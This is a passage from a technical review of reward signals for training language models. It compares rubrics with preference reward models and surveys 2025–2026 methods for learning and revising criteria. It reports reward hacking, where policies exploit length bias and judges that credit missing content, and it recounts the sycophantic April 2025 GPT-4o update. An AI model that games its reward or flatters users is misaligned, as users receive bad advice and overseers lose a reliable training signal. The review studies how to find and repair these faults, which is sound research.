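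DPO has the same problem even though it leaves out the reward model. Rafailov et al. (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that policies trained with DPO and similar methods also get worse as they move further from their starting point, often before finishing one pass through the dataset.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists several ways to improve the reward model, including using an ensemble of models and collecting new preferences during training. An ensemble can help when one model overrates an answer by chance, because the others probably won't overrate it too. It helps less with a bias found throughout the data, such as the preference for longer answers, because every model can learn it.

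These experiments don't show whether a policy exploits a preference model sooner than a rubric, because they used different policies, prompts and measures of true quality. Each of those measures was also another model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT has shown some of the same problems. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

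The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks they probably amplified the shift. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users can easily rate how pleasant an answer is to read, but may not know for weeks whether it was good advice.

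Before the release, the formal evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and hadn't specifically asked the testers to look for it. Some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

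Judging holistically, the testers noticed a problem that the list of evaluations didn't cover, although they apparently couldn't say exactly what it was. The users' preferences were misleading both in training and in the test before release.

The episode is less clear evidence about preference reward models. A thumbs-up rates one answer rather than comparing two, and OpenAI doesn't describe how it turned the ratings into a reward. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed only the ratings.

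### Finding and repairing the faults

The faults differ in how easily a developer can find them and in what it takes to repair them.

| Fault | How to find it | What could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge credits unmet criteria | Check verdicts against the answers | A better judge or narrower criteria |
| The rubric omits a quality | Read whole answers | A new criterion with enough weight |
| Easy criteria make up for an important one | Examine the weights and edit test answers | Grouping criteria or judging them together |
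| The reward model favours an irrelevant feature | Edit that feature and compare scores | New comparisons that separate it from quality |
| The reward model misjudges the trained policy's new answers | Ask people to judge those answers | New comparisons between them |

Wrong verdicts are the easiest errors to inspect because each concerns one statement about one answer. If an answer never tells the patient to wait, a clinician can see that the judge was wrong to credit it with doing so. Adding another criterion wouldn't help, since the same judge would have to apply it.

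The verdicts can all be correct even when a criterion is missing, so someone has to notice that the answers are getting worse and then work out why. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy because it had now identified the fault. A new criterion also needs enough weight to offset the others. The nursemaid's elbow rubric already had two criteria that rewarded a brief, focused answer, but several of the other 14 rewarded extra sections, lists and explanations.

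Faults in a preference reward model are harder to see because it gives only a total score. A developer can edit an answer and see how the score changes, as Fein and colleagues did by adding an expression of doubt, but that works only for features the developer already suspects. Faults are also harder to fix because there is no criterion to correct. If a policy has learned to open every reply about painkillers with an urgent warning, clinicians have to compare urgent and calm openings on routine questions, and the developer has to train the reward model on their choices.

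A normal model seldom raises a false alarm, so few such answers may exist before training. Some of the data needed for the repair therefore becomes available only after the policy has started to go wrong. Collecting this data repeatedly helps, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that each round of retraining on new human feedback brings a smaller improvement than the last.

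## Revising the taxonomy and combining the signals

A clinician who never listed "puts the urgent instruction first" as a criterion might still write "move this to the top" beside the buried instruction in Answer A. Criteria missing from the taxonomy can be drawn from comments like this, from recorded choices, or from the policy's own answers during training. Researchers have tried all three sources, mostly in 2026, but each can supply only the qualities that show up in it.

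### Criteria from comments in the margin

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki et al., 2026) starts from documents in which reviewers have commented on particular passages. A language model reads the comments and drafts a rubric. Each criterion includes examples and a description of when it applies, what concern to raise and how it differs from similar criteria. To test the draft, the model predicts the reviewer's comment on a passage and names the criteria it used. A judge then scores the prediction from 0 to 10 against the real comment. The model then rewrites, adds or merges criteria where the predictions were wrong. After ten rounds, the researchers keep the version that best predicts comments on a separate set of documents.

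Comments can capture criteria drift, because experts write them as they read. The rubric for one reviewer's comments on students' research proposals grew from five criteria to nine. The first draft covered faults such as missing citations and overly broad research questions. The criteria added in revision included one about literature reviews that list papers without comparing them.

Six of the test fields came with a reference rubric, so the researchers could have a judge compare the learned rubrics with it.

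| Agreement with the reference rubric (out of 10) | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the reference criteria | 8.07 | 9.24 |
| Precision (few unwarranted criteria) | 7.99 | 7.80 |
| Coverage and precision combined | 7.69 | 8.31 |

Coverage rose in five of the six fields and was already perfect in the sixth. Precision fell slightly on average, and the combined score improved in four fields. Over half of the total gain in coverage came from health, where coverage rose from 3.00 to 6.80. Across the other five fields, the combined score rose by only 0.2 on average.

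In these six fields, a language model had generated the comments from the reference rubrics, so the experiment shows that a model can reconstruct written criteria from comments based on them. That is easier than recovering standards that nobody wrote down. On two other tasks, which used human comments, the final rubric improved predictions by 0.42 points for research proposals and 0.73 for essays, compared with using no rubric. The average gain on the seven tasks with generated comments was 2.45.

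The researchers also told the model which passages the reviewer had commented on, so it didn't have to learn when a reviewer would comment. The rubric will miss any quality that influences experts without prompting a comment. Yoshida and colleagues used their rubrics to revise drafts but not to train a policy. They also didn't ask the same reviewers to write a rubric themselves, which would have shown whether comments reveal more than a questionnaire does.

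### Criteria fitted to recorded choices

A recorded choice contains less information than a comment, but developers already have millions of them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, introduced Rubric-ARM, which learns to write criteria from such choices. It consists of two models with 8 billion parameters each. The rubric writer sees only the prompt and produces a rubric. The judge sees the prompt, the rubric and two answers, and predicts which answer people chose. Both models train towards the same objective:

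maximise E[R], where R = 1 if the judge's prediction matches the recorded choice, and R = 0 if it doesn't

Nobody supplies a correct rubric. The rubric writer earns reward whenever its criteria lead the judge to the recorded choice.

Xu and colleagues train the judge while the rubric writer stays fixed, then the rubric writer while the judge stays fixed, and repeat. If both models trained at once, each would have to adapt to changes in the other. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 across ten benchmark measures, compared with 72.4 when they trained the rubric writer first. An earlier system that trained the two models separately, by imitation, averaged 70.1.

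Xu and colleagues also used Rubric-ARM to choose between a policy's answers and trained the policy on those choices with DPO. This policy averaged 51.7 on two tests of general chat, compared with 47.9 for one trained on the choices of an early Skywork reward model. This is evidence that learned criteria can train a policy better than a preference reward model can, but the two signals came from different data. Xu and colleagues did not fit a Bradley–Terry model to the same choices or train a policy on expert-written criteria.

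Criteria learned this way inherit the biases in annotators' choices. If annotators pick the longer answer in 70% of pairs, as in the earlier example, a criterion such as "covers the topic in depth" can earn the reward 70% of the time by leading the judge to favour longer answers. Training will then favour it over a criterion about medical accuracy that matches the recorded choice only 65% of the time. A developer who reads the depth criterion may not notice the bias, because the criterion sounds like something an expert would want.

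### Criteria written for each pair of answers

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Rubric System* that rubrics derived from preferences can pick up the biases of particular annotators or models, though they don't measure this. In their system, OpenRS, a language model with no special training as a judge lists the differences between two answers and writes weighted criteria about those differences. For each criterion, it rates one answer against the other from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). The overall score is the weighted average of these ratings.

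For the warfarin answers, the judge might write one criterion about putting the urgent instruction first, with a weight of 3, and another about warning signs, with a weight of 2. If B is much better on the first and slightly worse on the second, its score against A is (3 × 2 − 2 × 1)/5, or 0.8, so B wins. The fixed list had no criterion for order. The judge can add one here because the answers differ in order, but only if it detects that difference and treats it as important.

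The meta-rubric is a set of general instructions that guides the judge in choosing and weighting criteria. Jia and colleagues began with instructions written by experts, had a model propose edits, and kept the versions with which the judge agreed best with about 2,000 recorded human choices. If the people who made those choices favoured long answers, an edit that gives more weight to thoroughness could be kept, and it would then affect how the judge compares every pair.

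Jia and colleagues compared OpenRS with Skywork-Qwen, both built on Qwen3-8B. Skywork-Qwen scored about 3 points higher on RewardBench 2 and on a set of human choices between Chinese answers. OpenRS scored 10 points higher on RM-Bench and 16 points higher on JudgeBench, which mostly test whether a judge can identify the correct answer. Writing out differences and criteria may therefore help more with finding errors than with predicting what people like. It also takes more computation than producing one score, which could explain part of the gain.

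In a training experiment, Jia and colleagues replaced a reward model that gives each answer a single score with OpenRS, which used a judge with 235 billion parameters. The policy's average on five tests rose from 68.4 to 71.3, and one test accounted for nearly three quarters of the gain. When the same judge applied the system's principles to one answer at a time, the average was 69.4, so comparing answers contributed more than the principles did on their own. A run in which the same judge compared answers without criteria would show how much the criteria add.

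### Adding criteria during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria at every training step to keep up with the policy's changing answers. Its expert dataset covers physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, with about 18 human-written criteria per prompt. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria, and about eight of these remain after it removes duplicates. GRPO then trains the policy with a reward based on the old and new criteria together.

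In one of their examples, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers earn full marks, although one adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. Comparing them can produce a criterion that discourages such padding. But o3-mini's instructions require it to base each new criterion on one of the two answers rather than its own knowledge. If the policy never opens with the urgent instruction, comparing its answers will not produce a criterion that rewards doing so.

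Rezaei and colleagues justify the method by proving that the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. If the missing criteria have a total weight of 8, adding one of them with a weight of 3 reduces the bound to five eighths of its former size. But adding a mistaken criterion of the same weight would raise the total to 11, so the theorem gives a reason to add good criteria without showing how to recognise them.

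They trained Qwen2.5-7B and scored it on new questions using only the human-written criteria. The model scored 39.2 when trained with the original rubrics and 41.5 when trained with the added criteria, so the additions helped it meet standards that experts had set independently. A simpler version, in which o3-mini derived criteria from single answers, scored 40.9.

In general chat, the policy's win rate on the AlpacaEval test rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. With a correction for length, it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably explain much of the gain, even though some of the new criteria discouraged excessive detail. Rezaei and colleagues didn't test a version in which experts read the policy's answers and added criteria themselves.

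### Rewording and reweighting criteria

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) revise existing criteria between stages of training but don't allow new requirements. They are mainly concerned with judges that give credit for content an answer doesn't contain. To measure this, they used a model to delete the required content from 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

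During training, the judge gives each criterion three ratings: whether the answer meets the requirement, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest rating counts. A small model also answers factual questions using only the policy's answer, and the reward increases if the relevant facts are there.

After each stage, weight increases slightly for groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average. With the published settings, a group whose failure rate is 20 percentage points above average gains about 2% in weight. Limits on the changes stop a less important criterion from outweighing a more important one of the same type.

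GPT-5.4-mini also proposes clearer wording. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", because an answer could satisfy the first version by saying that guidelines vary by region. A revision takes effect only if it improves agreement with reference verdicts on other answers by a set margin and a check confirms that the requirement hasn't changed.

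The table gives accuracy scores on HealthBench's hard questions. Dr. GRPO is a variant of the GRPO optimiser and leaves the rubric unchanged.

| Policy | GRPO, fixed rubric | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.56 | 13.28 | 13.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.15 | 9.72 | 10.34 |
| Gemma-e2b | 13.07 | 14.94 | 15.68 |

MetaRubric improved on ordinary GRPO in every comparison, but switching the optimiser to Dr. GRPO gave most of the same benefit. The paper's largest gain, 20.4 points for Gemma-e2b on a test of biomedical questions, shrinks to 1.2 points when the baseline is Dr. GRPO. Each result comes from a single training run, and the paper doesn't combine MetaRubric's revisions with Dr. GRPO.

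When Fan and Yoon froze the rubrics' wording and weights, the Qwen3-4B policy scored 3.17 points lower, which suggests that the revisions matter. However, a new policy trained on the final rubrics from the start scored 9.04, barely above the untrained model's 8.83 and below the 10.56 for GRPO with the original rubrics. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions help because they respond to the policy's current errors. If so, MetaRubric resembles Rubric Dropout in varying what the reward emphasises during training, and its final list isn't necessarily a better taxonomy.

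### Who approves a new criterion

These methods differ in what a proposed change has to pass before it affects the reward.

| Method | Source of the change | Test it has to pass | New requirements allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida and colleagues | Reviewers' comments | Predicts other comments better | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Recorded choices | Helps the judge predict choices | Yes |
| Jia and colleagues, rules for one domain | Errors on recorded choices | Experts approve it, and it works on other data | Yes |
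| Rezaei and colleagues | Differences between the policy's answers | Doesn't duplicate another criterion | Yes |
| Fan and Yoon | The policy's answers | A model approves it, and agreement improves | No |

Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria that Fan and Yoon started from, but GPT-5.4-mini proposed the changes, reviewed them and supplied the reference verdicts. Fan and Yoon report revisions to 4,727 of the 10,448 criteria (45.2%). That many revisions is hard to reconcile with the published settings, which allow at most one proposal between stages, unless the limit applies to each prompt separately. No physician approved the new wording, and GPT-5.4-mini is one of the judges that usually failed to detect deleted content.

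Clearer wording can also change what a criterion requires. A physician who wrote "considers the patient's location" might have wanted the model to ask for it, or might have accepted a warning that the advice varies by region. The revised version requires one or the other, so a physician should decide whether it is right.

Experts would need nearly 750 hours to check every proposed criterion if each took a minute. The expert dataset that Rezaei and colleagues used has 1,864 prompts, and eight new criteria per prompt over three passes through the data come to about 45,000.

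Approving general principles takes experts less time. In OpenRS, experts review changes to the rules for a particular domain, and these rules raised accuracy on the Chinese preference data from 80.9% to 82.3%. The 119 medical principles that Lyu and colleagues developed with physicians serve a similar purpose. But an expert who approves a principle hasn't seen the criteria that a model will later derive from it.

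A model can draft part of an expert taxonomy if experts then check the draft and take responsibility for it. Without that check, the result is a model's revision of an expert list, though it may still be a useful reward. None of these studies compared a policy trained on all of a model's proposed criteria with one trained on only those that experts approved, so it is unknown how expert approval affects a policy.

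### Learning weights for an expert list

Developers can also let experts choose the qualities and use preference data to learn how much each quality counts. Nath and colleagues (2024) did this for summaries of customers' opinions. Specifying the features of a good summary in advance cut the preference data they needed by a factor of 21, to 940 samples. A model that only has to learn how to weigh known features needs fewer examples than one that also has to find the features in the text.

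The saving depends on having the right features. Suppose a Bradley–Terry model's only features are whether each warfarin answer meets the four original criteria. The answers differ on just one criterion, listing the warning signs, which A meets and B doesn't. Fitting the model therefore turns B's lead of 1.10 into a weight of −1.10 for listing warning signs, which penalizes any answer that lists them, even though the clinicians were responding to the order of the contents.

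Requiring positive weights makes this kind of conflict visible. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests a method in which every weight is positive, the weights add up to 1, and each choice rules out any weights that would imply the opposite choice. Suppose a clinician rates answers on urgency, with weight u, and completeness, with weight 1 − u:

| The chosen answer's ratings, compared with the other's | What the choice implies |
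|---|---|
| 2 higher on urgency, 1 lower on completeness | u is above 1/3 |
| 1 lower on urgency, 3 higher on completeness | u is below 3/4 |
| 1 higher on urgency, 3 lower on completeness | u is above 3/4 |

Any weight between a third and three quarters fits the first two choices, but no weight fits all three. The choices may be inconsistent, or a criterion may be missing, but the clinician may also be combining the two qualities in some way other than a weighted sum.

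*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* applied the method to 80 people from MultiPref, a preference dataset, using up to eight earlier choices from each. It found that the method can detect such conflicts, but the inferred weights still need a separate check for errors.

More recent systems combine expert criteria and learned scores in other ways. Geng and colleagues included the criteria in their medical reward model's input, and LexRM learned from pairs scored with a rubric. To find out whether a taxonomy saves as much annotation in law or medicine as it did for opinion summaries, researchers would have to train reward models on the same experts' choices, with and without the expert features, using different amounts of data.
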